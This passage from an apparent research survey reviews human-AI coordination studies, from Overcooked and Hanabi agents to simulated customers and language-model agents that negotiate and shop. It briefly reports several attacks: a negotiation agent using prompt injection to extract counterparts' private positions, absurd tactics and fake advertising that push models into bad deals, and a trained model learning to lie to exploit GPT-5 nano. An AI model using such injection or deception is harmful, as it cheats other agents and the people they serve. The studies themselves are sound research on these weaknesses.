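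They suggest that the effect shrank because people adapt. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying soup always took the same path to the serving counter, even if someone was standing in it. People could learn this and stay out of the way, but the proxy could not. People's adaptation helped the human-trained agent less because that agent needed less adjustment from its partner.

The quality of the human model also mattered. The human-trained agent did less well in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the model was poor. In a separate simulation, a planning program did well when it had an exact model of its partner. When it planned from the training model but played with the proxy, the two often got stuck in a loop and scored little or nothing for the rest of the game.

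The human-trained agent's practice partner behaved less predictably than a self-play partner, so the agent may instead have succeeded because it learned to deal with more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because population training hadn't helped, but their population had only three agents.

### Secret codes in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi, where agents invented the private hint codes mentioned earlier, shows how little variety self-play may give an agent. As *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) explains, players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, scoring up to 25 points. They see everyone's cards except their own, so they depend on each other's hints.

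Researchers look for such codes with *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. The two copies of DORA that did so badly together in Diplomacy failed this kind of test. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports the same problem in Hanabi, where agents from one strong self-play method coordinated with themselves but not with any other agent trained by that method.

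*Other-play*, the method introduced there, randomly swaps equivalent features of the game during training. One player's blue may be the other's red, so a code that gives blue a special meaning stops working. The method improved cross-play significantly but doesn't remove every arbitrary convention. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, other-play agents averaged 23.98 points with themselves, 17.36 in cross-play and 12.18 in teams with Clone Bot, a stand-in for human players. The paper's own method did better with Clone Bot, even in a basic version that used no conventions.

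### Practising with many partners

Instead of preventing conventions, a designer can train an agent to cope with many of them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, did this with a method called *fictitious co-play*:

1. Train 32 self-play agents separately. Because they start from different random settings, they can end up with different conventions.
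2. Keep three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. The earlier versions stand in for less skilled partners.
3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent to score well with them. Since these partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them.

Diplodocus avoided unfamiliar conventions in Diplomacy by staying close to recorded human play, but fictitious co-play uses no human records.

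The less skilled partners turned out to be essential. The table shows the average number of soups delivered in a game of 540 steps, with and without the earlier versions in the training pool:

| Test partner | All three versions | Fully trained only |
|---|---|---|
| Human model | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The number of separately trained agents mattered less. With the human model, a pool built from only four agents gave 8.4 deliveries. Increasing the number of agents from 32 to 128 made almost no difference.

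Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with various agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with self-play, population or human-trained agents. As in Carroll and colleagues' study, the human-trained agent did better than the self-play agent.

The agents' behaviour suggests why. In kitchens with two pots, people and the fictitious co-play agent used both. The fictitious co-play agent chose its preferred pot only about 55% of the time, while the other agents strongly preferred one pot. People also spent much of the game standing still, which a fully trained self-play partner rarely does.

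Scores didn't fully predict which partners people liked. Teams with the human-trained agent delivered about as many soups as teams with the population agent, but people clearly preferred the human-trained one. They also preferred fictitious co-play to the human-trained agent, though this preference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

These results support the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely, since practice with varied machines helped more than practice with a human model. However, Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded games per kitchen, and they used half of that data for the human model their agent practiced with. Practice with a better human model, or with several different ones, might have helped as much.

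### Human-trained agents with machine partners

In the same study, Strouse and colleagues ran a rare test in the other direction, pairing their human-trained agents with 60 unfamiliar self-play agents of varying skill and design, none of which had learned from human play. The human-trained agents did significantly worse with these partners than the fictitious co-play agents, and the gap was even larger with untrained partners. Practice with a human model therefore prepared agents less well for machine partners than practice with a variety of machines.

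This comparison doesn't show how much worse the human-trained agents did because their partners were machines. The fictitious co-play agents had an advantage because they had trained with partners made in much the same way as the test partners. The fictitious co-play agents also did better with the human model, so part of the gap probably arose because they were better at adapting in general.

A cleaner experiment would build one training pool from several human models and another from equally skilled self-play agents, train an agent on each, and then swap the agents' partners. Dezfouli and colleagues similarly swapped their two adversaries.

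### When people want something else

All the partners in a fictitious co-play pool learn by trying to raise the game score, but a person may have other preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the problem in a kitchen called Distant Tomato. The players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are far away, so every agent in the pool learned to cook onions. If a partner started a tomato soup, the agent trained with this pool added onions and made the soup worthless.

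Yu and colleagues tested this with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot. The fictitious co-play agent averaged 15.6 points with this partner, while an agent trained with their own method, *hidden-utility self-play*, averaged 277.9.

Their method gives some of the training partners a private goal,

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₘφₘ,

where each φ records whether a certain event has happened, such as someone picking up an onion, and each w is a randomly chosen weight. If the weight for picking up onions is negative, the partner will tend to avoid them. The partner learns to pursue its private goal while its teammate pursues the game score. After removing partners that behave almost identically, Yu and colleagues use them for half of the pool and ordinary score-seeking agents for the rest.

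The scripted partner was an extreme case, so they also recruited 60 volunteers and split them into five groups, one per kitchen. When the volunteers in Distant Tomato tried to score as highly as possible, the new agent correctly added a tomato to a partly filled pot an average of 1.41 times a game, while the fictitious co-play agent never did. With people who preferred onions, the two agents scored almost the same, 340 and 344, so preparing for unusual preferences barely lowered the score. These averages are rough, though, because each kitchen had only about a dozen people.

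In three of the original onion-only kitchens, the new method made little difference when agents were paired with Carroll and colleagues' human models, and careful training mattered more. In one position in Asymmetric Advantages, the best published score with these models had been 141, but Yu and colleagues' own version of fictitious co-play scored 283. Differences between scores from different studies may therefore reflect the training more than the method.

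### Finding partners that really differ

Hidden-utility self-play needs a designer to list the events that people might care about. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, generate different partners without such a list. They point out that agents can move differently and still follow the same plan. Two cooks who take different routes to the same pot may work well together, so including both in the pool of partners adds little variety.

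Their method, CoMeDi, uses cross-play to measure the difference. Each new convention πₙ is a pair of policies trained to score well together but badly with earlier conventions. It maximises

J(πₙ, πₙ) − α max J(πₙ, π*),

where J is the average score, α is a weight, and the maximum covers every earlier convention π*. If even the most compatible earlier convention works badly with the new one, the new one probably involves a different plan.

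On its own, this goal can teach agents to cheat. An agent might leave a plate in an odd place at the start of a game, then cooperate if its partner picks up the plate and sabotage the game if not. The cross-play score is then very low even though both conventions divide the work the same way.

To prevent this, Sarkar and colleagues start some training games with a mixture of moves made with the agent's own partner and moves made with a partner from another convention. At a random moment, the game switches to ordinary cooperation without any signal. The agent can no longer use the secret test to tell whether it should cooperate, so it no longer benefits from sabotage.

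An agent trained on the resulting conventions was then paired with people in Overcooked. It scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play or with partners chosen for their different movements, and it surpassed the human level.

### New partners and new kitchens

Two studies from 2026 extend this work. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) describes a two-level agent called IAD. The upper level picks one of five or six *skills* based on how the partner has been behaving, and the lower level chooses moves to suit that skill. During training, the agent earns a bonus when different skills lead to different moves, which keeps the skills from converging on the same behaviour.

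These are the average scores for IAD and a fictitious co-play agent (FCP) trained with the same pool of self-play partners:

| Kitchen | FCP, new self-play partners | FCP, human model | IAD, new self-play partners | IAD, human model | IAD, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 138 | 119 | 173 | 149 | 118 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 91 | 80 | 141 | 124 | 198 |
| Coordination Ring | 84 | 79 | 115 | 97 | 60 |
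| Counter Circuit | 51 | 38 | 60 | 44 | 63 |
| Forced Coordination | 37 | 31 | 44 | 35 | 35 |

Both agents scored 5% to 28% lower with the human model than with the new self-play partners. Part of that drop may come from the human model itself, since Ahmad and colleagues note that it sometimes stalls.

The scores in the last column come from play with 24 people. IAD scored much higher with them than with the human model in Asymmetric Advantages, and much lower in Coordination Ring, so the human model was a poor guide to the score in a particular kitchen. Ahmad and colleagues also tested HiPT, an earlier two-level agent, with people. IAD beat it in all five kitchens, both with people and with the human model, so the model was a better guide to which agent would win.

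All the agents described so far trained in the kitchens where they would later play. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Their method, CECP, trains several self-play agents in many computer-generated kitchens and keeps early, middle and late versions of each agent. It then trains a final agent with these versions as partners, in similarly varied kitchens.

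A simpler game shows why both kinds of variety matter. Two players score only if they both go to the same one of two goals. Self-play and fictitious co-play agents failed when the goals moved. A self-play agent trained with many goal positions coped with new positions but did worse with a new partner. When both the partner and the positions were new, it scored about half as much as CECP.

Zhang and colleagues also tested six methods with 73 people, who each played one short game with every method in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five methods, including fictitious co-play and CoMeDi, even though it had never trained in either kitchen and four of the others had. People rated CECP as more adaptable and less frustrating.

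CECP has an extra component that predicts the state of the kitchen after the next step, which requires some prediction of the partner's move. The agent did worse in cross-play without this component. The agent's internal activity also contained information about its partner's skill, and its behaviour changed to match. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent is holding an onion, the nearer pot needs two more onions, and the farther pot needs one. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, which the partner can then finish filling. With a beginner, it more often walks to the farther pot and completes the soup itself.

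This result shows that an agent can become a better partner for people by practising with more varied machines. It doesn't show whether human data would help, because none of the six methods used any for training.

### Assistants and simulated customers

Developers of language-model assistants often test them with another language model that plays the user. This simulated user is a model of a human, like the proxy in Overcooked. If the simulated user is easier to help than a real person, the test makes the assistant look better than it is, and an assistant trained with that user may learn the wrong habits.

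Two 2026 studies tested this using τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. A simulated customer gets written instructions, such as to return an order or book a flight. The assistant must find the right records, follow company rules and make the changes. An automatic check then compares the final database with the expected one.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models given the same tasks. The assistant, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time.

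The simulated customers wrote quite differently from people. For example, these are the figures for GPT-4o:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Try a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A simulated customer might give a name, email address, order number and date all at once, while a person would only ask for help with a return. When something went wrong, people were more likely to complain, while simulated customers politely tried something else. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the simulators create an "easy mode", but they did not test which of these differences raised the success rate.

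A simulator can produce realistic success rates without behaving realistically. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the success rates with each simulator to those with people. The average gap was 9.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17.2 for GPT-5.1. Separate groups of people differed by 8.1 points, so GPT-4o predicted the results almost as well as another group of people would have, despite writing so differently. That may be good enough for some tests, but an assistant trained with GPT-4o would still adapt to long, polite messages.

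By contrast, the assistant succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people, probably because these models were bad at following the task instructions.

The measure of success is open to question. People thought the assistant had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check marked as failures. In a third of the conversations that the check marked as successes, they thought the assistant had failed or only partly succeeded.

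Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with a simulated customer can understate or overstate how often an assistant succeeds with people. They used GPT-4o as both the assistant and the simulated customer, and picked 18 shopping tasks with simulated success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, for an average of 50%. With people in the United States, the average was 45.2%, but the differences were larger for some groups of tasks. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that always failed with the simulated customer, and only 39% of the time on tasks that had a 60% success rate in simulation.

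Some of this may be chance, because the simulated rates came from five attempts per task. With a true success rate of 20%, all five attempts would fail about a third of the time.

The simulator also represented some people better than others. The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success averaged 50.6% for the first group and 39.4% for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though only 22 people that age spoke African American Vernacular English.

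The assistant's success rate also depended on which model simulated the customer. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same assistant succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The people in both studies were acting out instructions rather than handling their own orders, so real customers may differ from the simulators in other ways. Neither study trained an assistant with simulated users and then tried it with people, as the Overcooked researchers did with their agents.

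The Overcooked results suggest training assistants with a wide range of simulated customers, including some who are terse, confused or bad at explaining what they want. Such customers may be hard to simulate. When Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a more human-like role for GPT-5-mini, some of its habits became more like people's, but its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

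## Language-model agents that bargain and trade with each other

An assistant may also deal with a program that is the actual other party, rather than a simulated customer standing in for a person. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate. The suppliers or shoppers they deal with may use agents too.

Most developers don't set out to exploit people with these agents, but training still fits the agents to people. A model first learns to predict text, most of which people wrote. Developers then train it to give answers that human raters prefer, often by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program does more of whatever earns it a reward. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training for human users may make a model too accommodating when it talks to another model. Trivedi and colleagues note that the text and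 the reward model are both fixed, so neither responds strategically as the model improves.

An agent may do badly against another machine because the machine behaves unlike a person, or because the agent is bad at the task. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives two examples that look like lack of skill. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they did when the agents were equally capable, and one agent with a budget of $500 bought an iPhone for $900, a price a human seller would also have accepted.

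Separating the two causes would require running the same agent, with the same tactics, against people and machines, which researchers have rarely done. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, at least put people and machines in the same games under identical conditions. The machines were several leading language models and some purpose-built programs that reasoned with probabilities. The purpose-built programs earned the most, with aggressive offers that other players often rejected. People and language models did about equally well overall, but we can't infer from similar totals whether the same tactics work on both.

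The other experiments below mostly pair machines with machines. Most used models from 2025 or earlier, which newer ones have since replaced, so differences between older and newer models are the best clue to whether an effect will last.

### Does human bargaining advice work on machines?

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition for negotiating agents that researchers at MIT held in February 2025. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote prompts, or instructions, for language models. In the final round, every agent negotiated twice with every other agent in each of three scenarios: the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. There were 180,098 negotiations, including those in a preliminary round.

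In the scenario where the two sides haggled over a chair, one side's gain was the other's loss. The other two scenarios involved several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on the issues that mattered less to them. For example, a tenant might accept a higher rent in return for an earlier moving date.

GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, such as friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, such as firmness and pushing one's own interests. Vaccaro and colleagues then estimated how the two scores were related to each outcome:

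outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error.

Warm agents did better than cold ones in all three scenarios and left their counterparts more satisfied. Dominant agents also gained more when haggling over the chair.

Warm agents had an advantage because they reached a deal more often, although in the rental and job negotiations they earned fewer points from the deals they made. Dominant agents got better terms but made fewer deals. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 90% of the time and earns 50 points from each, while a dominant one reaches a deal 70% of the time and earns 60. The warm agent averages 45 points per negotiation and the dominant one 42.

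The transcripts fit this account. Warm agents asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive language, all of which were associated with reaching a deal. Dominant agents had longer conversations, which more often ended without a deal.

So advice meant for human negotiators carried over to machines, at least in the direction of its effect. A plausible reason is that the models learned from human writing, in which friendliness tends to get a friendly response. But participants chose how warm to make their prompts, and those who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways, while the formula accounts only for dominance.

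The satisfaction scores also came from models. Vaccaro and colleagues checked them against human ratings and found a correlation of 0.58, so one set of ratings accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Since no people negotiated, we can't tell whether warmth helps more or less against a machine than against a person.

### Tactics that work only on machines

One of the agents that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, which means putting text in a message that gets the other model to follow instructions it should ignore. The injected text got its counterparts to reveal their private bargaining positions. Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a person would probably recognise such a request as inappropriate. The tactic counted against the agent even among machines, because it ranked in the bottom 12% for its counterparts' satisfaction,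 which was part of the final result.

The overall winner was instead prompted to prepare by reasoning step by step about its goals, its limits and the other side's priorities before making an offer, and to keep this reasoning hidden. Vaccaro and colleagues count this as an AI-specific strategy too, but it doesn't rely on any weakness in the counterpart, and good preparation should also help against people.

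Some tactics sway models without hidden instructions. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a Microsoft report by Huang, Payne and colleagues, tested about 30,000 generated tactics, many of which relied on absurd stories or invented rules. The agents negotiated a simple sale of coffee beans. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so both gained at any price in between. When GPT-5 played both sides without special tactics, all 1,000 negotiations ended at a price in that range.

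Huang and colleagues then gave the buyer the absurd tactics and counted how often the seller accepted a loss:

| Seller | Negotiations that ended in a loss for the seller |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | 17.1% |

The tactics probably caused GPT-5's losses. If it lost money in 0.5% of negotiations even without the tactics, a run of 1,000 without a loss would happen less than 1% of the time. It's harder to say how much of Qwen3-4B's much higher loss rate was due to the tactics, because a small model might agree to some bad deals without them.

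The same models generally resisted well-known tactics such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority. Huang and colleagues suspect that safety training mainly covers manipulation that works on people, since people write the training text, judge the answers and invent most of the test attacks. A tactic that no person would fall for rarely comes up in any of these stages, so the model hasn't learned to resist it and tries to be helpful.

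The experiment had no human sellers, so it does not clearly show damage from training fitted to people. The claim that people would dismiss these tactics is plausible but untested. The low rates for the stronger models are averages over thousands of tactics, most of which failed, so an attacker who kept only the successful ones might do much better.

### A market in which the first offer wins

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by a language model. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and building contractors in another.

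A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, asked them questions, received proposals and paid for one. Its score was

V × F − P,

where V is the value of the order to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. V was twice the average price of the items. If they cost $10 on average, a suitable meal for $9 scores 11, but the same meal at a restaurant without live music scores −9.

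When Bansal and colleagues gave each agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Scores were lower when the agents had to search for themselves, but the stronger models still beat a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored the other requirements.

When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total score fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which was set to do very little reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw.

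All the models favoured the first proposal they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third. In the most balanced case, GPT-4.1 picked the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that businesses in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from improving what they sell.

A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, so these percentages don't measure how much the bias harms customers. But the bias could help explain why customers do worse with longer lists. An agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first and accept it.

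The bias would presumably also favour a human seller who replied first, so it isn't specific to dealing with machines. It matters more among machines because they can reply almost at once and compete on speed. Training for conversations with people may contribute, since a chat assistant usually has one message to answer and no reason to wait for a second. Bansal and colleagues did not test this explanation. Every model they tested had the bias, so they suspect a deeper limitation in how models make decisions over time.

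Greater capability didn't remove the tendency to accept the first proposal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some tests, even though it was the best at resisting false advertising, which included fake awards, made-up reviews, scare stories about competitors and prompt injection. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of the false advertising, while GPT-4o and two small open models often paid the dishonest businesses. Sales tricks designed for people can therefore work on models too, but the stronger models were less susceptible.

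Some failures were due to incompetence and would probably have happened with human sellers too. Qwen3-14B, another open model, sometimes stopped before paying or bought from one business after another without comparing them.

### Shopping pages designed for people

Many shopping agents will read pages that online shops have designed to influence people, rather than negotiate with a seller's agent. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested three models on a mock shopping site that showed eight products in two rows of four. The tests covered eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each kind, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and promotional tags.

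They then estimated how much each feature contributed to a product's appeal, using a formula of the same form as the quantal-response formula for attackers in security games. The table shows how each tag would affect a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The figures for limited stock follow from the published estimates.

| Tag | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
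|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Only a few left | 9.3% | 9.1% | 7.3% |

The shop's own endorsement helped a great deal, as it does with people. The warning about limited stock did not help with any model, and its effect was statistically clear only for Gemini, where it was negative.

A product's position on the page strongly affected how often the agents chose it, and the effect differed by model. If position had no effect, an agent choosing among eight identical products would pick each one 12.5% of the time. The estimates imply that GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left product about 37% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 would most often pick the second product in the top row, about 27% of the time, and Gemini the third, about 20%. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received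 a plain list of data instead of a web page.

In Bansal and colleagues' market, by contrast, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for any position when three identical businesses appeared in a list of search results. Those agents had fewer options and could question the businesses before choosing. A model's position bias therefore depends on the task, so a seller can't assume that a bias seen in one shop will appear in another.

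Allouah and colleagues did not run the experiment with people, but they note that the models' price sensitivity was broadly similar to earlier estimates for human shoppers. A 1% price rise cut a product's sales by about 1.6% to 2.2%. The three models differed so much from each other in other ways that most of them must also differ from people.

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measures the strength of a sales cue by how much more a product with the cue can cost before an AI shopper switches to a rival without it. At equal prices, the shopper nearly always chose a product marked as scarce, but this preference disappeared once that product cost about 2% more.

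Other cues were worth much more. Support from an authority was worth about 20%, and describing the choice in terms of gains or losses about 22%. Claims about a product's popularity were worth around 1% when weak or moderate, 13% when strong and 21% when very strong. So some cues still had large effects in this October 2026 study. Scarcity is known to work well on people, but that finding comes from earlier research on persuasion, and the study tried only one wording of the scarcity cue.

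Some shopping mistakes had nothing to do with pages designed for people. Allouah and colleagues showed agents several identical products, one of which was 1% cheaper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed the cheapest one more than 63% of the time, while GPT-4o missed it 25% of the time and the newer GPT-4.1 about 9%. Mistakes became much rarer when the discount was 10%. This looks like a lack of skill that is shrinking in newer models, and missing a 1% discount costs the buyer little.

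A seller can also use a language model to tailor its product page to AI buyers. Allouah and colleagues gave a model the sales figures for all eight products and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. Between 200 trials before the change and 200 after it, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but a quarter of them produced large gains, up to 23.6 points. We don't know whether people would also have preferred the new descriptions.

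Such gains may not last when the model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official version, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row, and sales shifted substantially between products. A seller who had tailored a page to the preview would have had to redo it.

### Echoing

In a long conversation, an agent may start to play its counterpart's role, which Shekkizhar and colleagues call *echoing*. In one of their examples, an agent that was supposed to book a hotel room for a customer began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package. The hotel's agent accepted the package without objecting to the switch in roles.

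The researchers tested 22 customer agents, counting different reasoning settings of a model separately, with three seller agents. The agents booked hotel rooms, bought cars and negotiated supply contracts in more than 2,500 conversations. Each agent had its own instructions, private information and goals that partly conflicted with its counterpart's. GPT-4o then judged whether either agent had abandoned its role. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers in 91% of a sample of 150 conversations.

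The rates differed greatly between models and between kinds of transaction:

| Customer agent | Lowest rate of echoing | Highest rate of echoing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 17% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 73% |

On average, echoing began after seven or eight turns. The agents still completed a transaction in 93% of all conversations, so a developer who checked only whether the booking went through would miss the problem.

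Models that reasoned before answering echoed 32.8% of the time, compared with 37.7% for those that didn't, and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference. Stronger instructions, such as telling the customer's agent that it was not responsible for the hotel's revenue, reduced echoing in some models but did not eliminate it.

Making each agent state its role in a separate field of every message worked better, lowering the average to about 9%. However, this test covered only the GPT and Claude models. It left out Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest rate, so the drop from the overall average looks bigger than it was.

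Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that echoing is specific to conversations between agents, because a person would notice and correct it. Their argument is reasonable, but they didn't test the same agents with people. The agent's unfamiliar role may matter as much as having a machine counterpart. Customers' agents echoed more often than sellers' agents, and a chat assistant normally plays the helpful provider. When it acts as a customer, its counterpart talks the way it usually would, which may draw it back into the provider's role. Pairing the same customer agents with human salespeople would show how much of the effect depends on a machine counterpart.

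Two open Llama models from Meta echoed only about 10% of the time, less than many larger models, so size alone doesn't explain the differences, and details of training probably matter. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 echoed much less than the older GPT-4o. Echoing may be fading in some model families, although the test included no models from 2026.

### When training makes agents opportunistic

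Developers could instead train agents by having them practise with each other. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can make agents trained this way greedy. The researchers studied *social dilemmas*, in which each player can gain by acting selfishly, but everyone is worse off if all the players are selfish. The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example.

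One of their games, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player gets a private card showing rock, paper or scissors. The coins are worth 10 points each to the player with the winning card and 1 point each to the other. The players send one message each, then secretly ask for a number of coins. If both ask for all ten, they get five each. They then see each other's cards and requests.

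Suppose a cooperative player asks for all the coins with the winning card and none with the losing card, while a greedy player always asks for all ten. If each player has the winning card half the time, the rules give these average points per round:

| | Against a cooperative player | Against a greedy player |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative player's points | 50 | 25 |
| Greedy player's points | 52.5 | 27.5 |

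Greed earns 2.5 points more in either case, but two greedy players get little more than half as much as two cooperative ones.

Piche and colleagues trained several open models on Trust-and-Split, a version of it without messages, and a prisoner's dilemma. Each model played against itself and learned to raise its own score. In all three games, the models ended up near the greedy score. In Trust-and-Split, the copies told each other the truth about their cards but still asked for all the coins.

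A greedy agent can also learn to exploit a commercial model. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, against GPT-5 nano, which did not learn during the experiment. Qwen did badly at first but pulled ahead after about 150 training steps, and its lead kept growing. It sometimes lied about its card, and GPT-5 nano accepted the misleading proposals.

This resembles the attack on KataGo because Qwen trained against one frozen opponent. It is weaker evidence about the best models, since GPT-5 nano was the smallest version of GPT-5 and cost limited the researchers to one run. A person might also have beaten GPT-5 nano by lying, so the result doesn't show that the model is more vulnerable to machines than to people.

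One possible remedy is to reward each agent for the two players' combined score. Agents trained this way cooperated perfectly with each other, but greedy agents easily exploited them.

Piche and colleagues propose *Advantage Alignment* instead. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it has a positive *advantage*, meaning that it led to a better result than usual. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage at time t with

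A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k),

where A₁ is the agent's advantage and A₂ is its counterpart's, and the sum covers every earlier time k. The number γ is below 1, so older events count for less, and β sets the weight of the whole addition.

If the agent has done well so far, the sum is positive and training favours actions that benefit the counterpart. If it has done badly, the sum is negative and training favours actions that hurt the counterpart. The agent thus learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment. In half of the training games, it plays against earlier versions of itself, which gives it more varied opponents.

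In the prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents learned *tit-for-tat*, cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. They cooperated with each other and lost only the first round to a player who always defected. In the splitting game without messages, agents playing each other got about 86% of the full cooperative score. In Trust-and-Split, they cooperated with cooperative agents and almost always refused to cooperate with greedy ones.

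The researchers then trained new agents to beat the Advantage Alignment agents in Trust-and-Split. These attackers learned to cooperate because that earned them the most. But the test used only the six of eight training runs in which Advantage Alignment had produced good cooperation. The method doesn't always work, so a developer would have to check each trained agent before using it.

Repeated games also make this kind of defence easier, because an agent can punish a greedy counterpart in the next round. In a single sale between strangers, tit-for-tat has no earlier move to copy, and the agent would need some other protection against a counterpart that lies about what the goods are worth to it. Agents that keep learning after deployment face another risk. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) found that one small language model could learn to steer another's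 learning towards outcomes the first could exploit.

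## Recognising the kind of counterpart and adapting to it

A program that could detect whether its opponent was a person or a machine could use a policy tuned to people against people and a safer policy, such as an equilibrium, against machines. Sometimes a label identifies the opponent, for example if a website marks its bots. Otherwise the program has to infer the kind of opponent from the opponent's moves.

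### Updating a belief

The usual method starts from a list of *types*, each of which is a complete policy that the opponent might be following. The program assigns each type a probability and updates it after every move by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a type ∝ old probability × chance that this type would make the observed move.

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors the human type plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, as before. The machine type plays scissors half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, and both types are equally likely at first. If the opponent plays rock, the odds of a human rise from 1:1 to 2:1, because the human type plays rock twice as often. Scissors halves the odds, and paper leaves them unchanged. After three rocks, one paper and one scissors, the odds are 4:1, so the probability that the opponent is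 human is 80%.

To choose a response, the program can then combine types and beliefs into one predicted policy, weighting each type by its probability, as *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) shows. Here the prediction is 45% rock, 25% paper and 30% scissors. The best response is paper, which earns an average of 0.15 a round, compared with 0.25 if the opponent is certain to be the human type.

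When the opponent is the human type, the odds in favour of that type grow by a factor of about 1.19 per round, so the program typically needs about 27 rounds to assign it a probability of 99%. If the machine type instead plays all three moves equally often, the two types are more alike, and the program needs nearly 80 rounds.

Bayes' rule only compares the listed types with each other, so it can't reveal that none of them fits. Suppose the program favours the machine type and so plays rock. An opponent who always plays paper will win every round, and the program's belief will never change, because both types play paper a quarter of the time.

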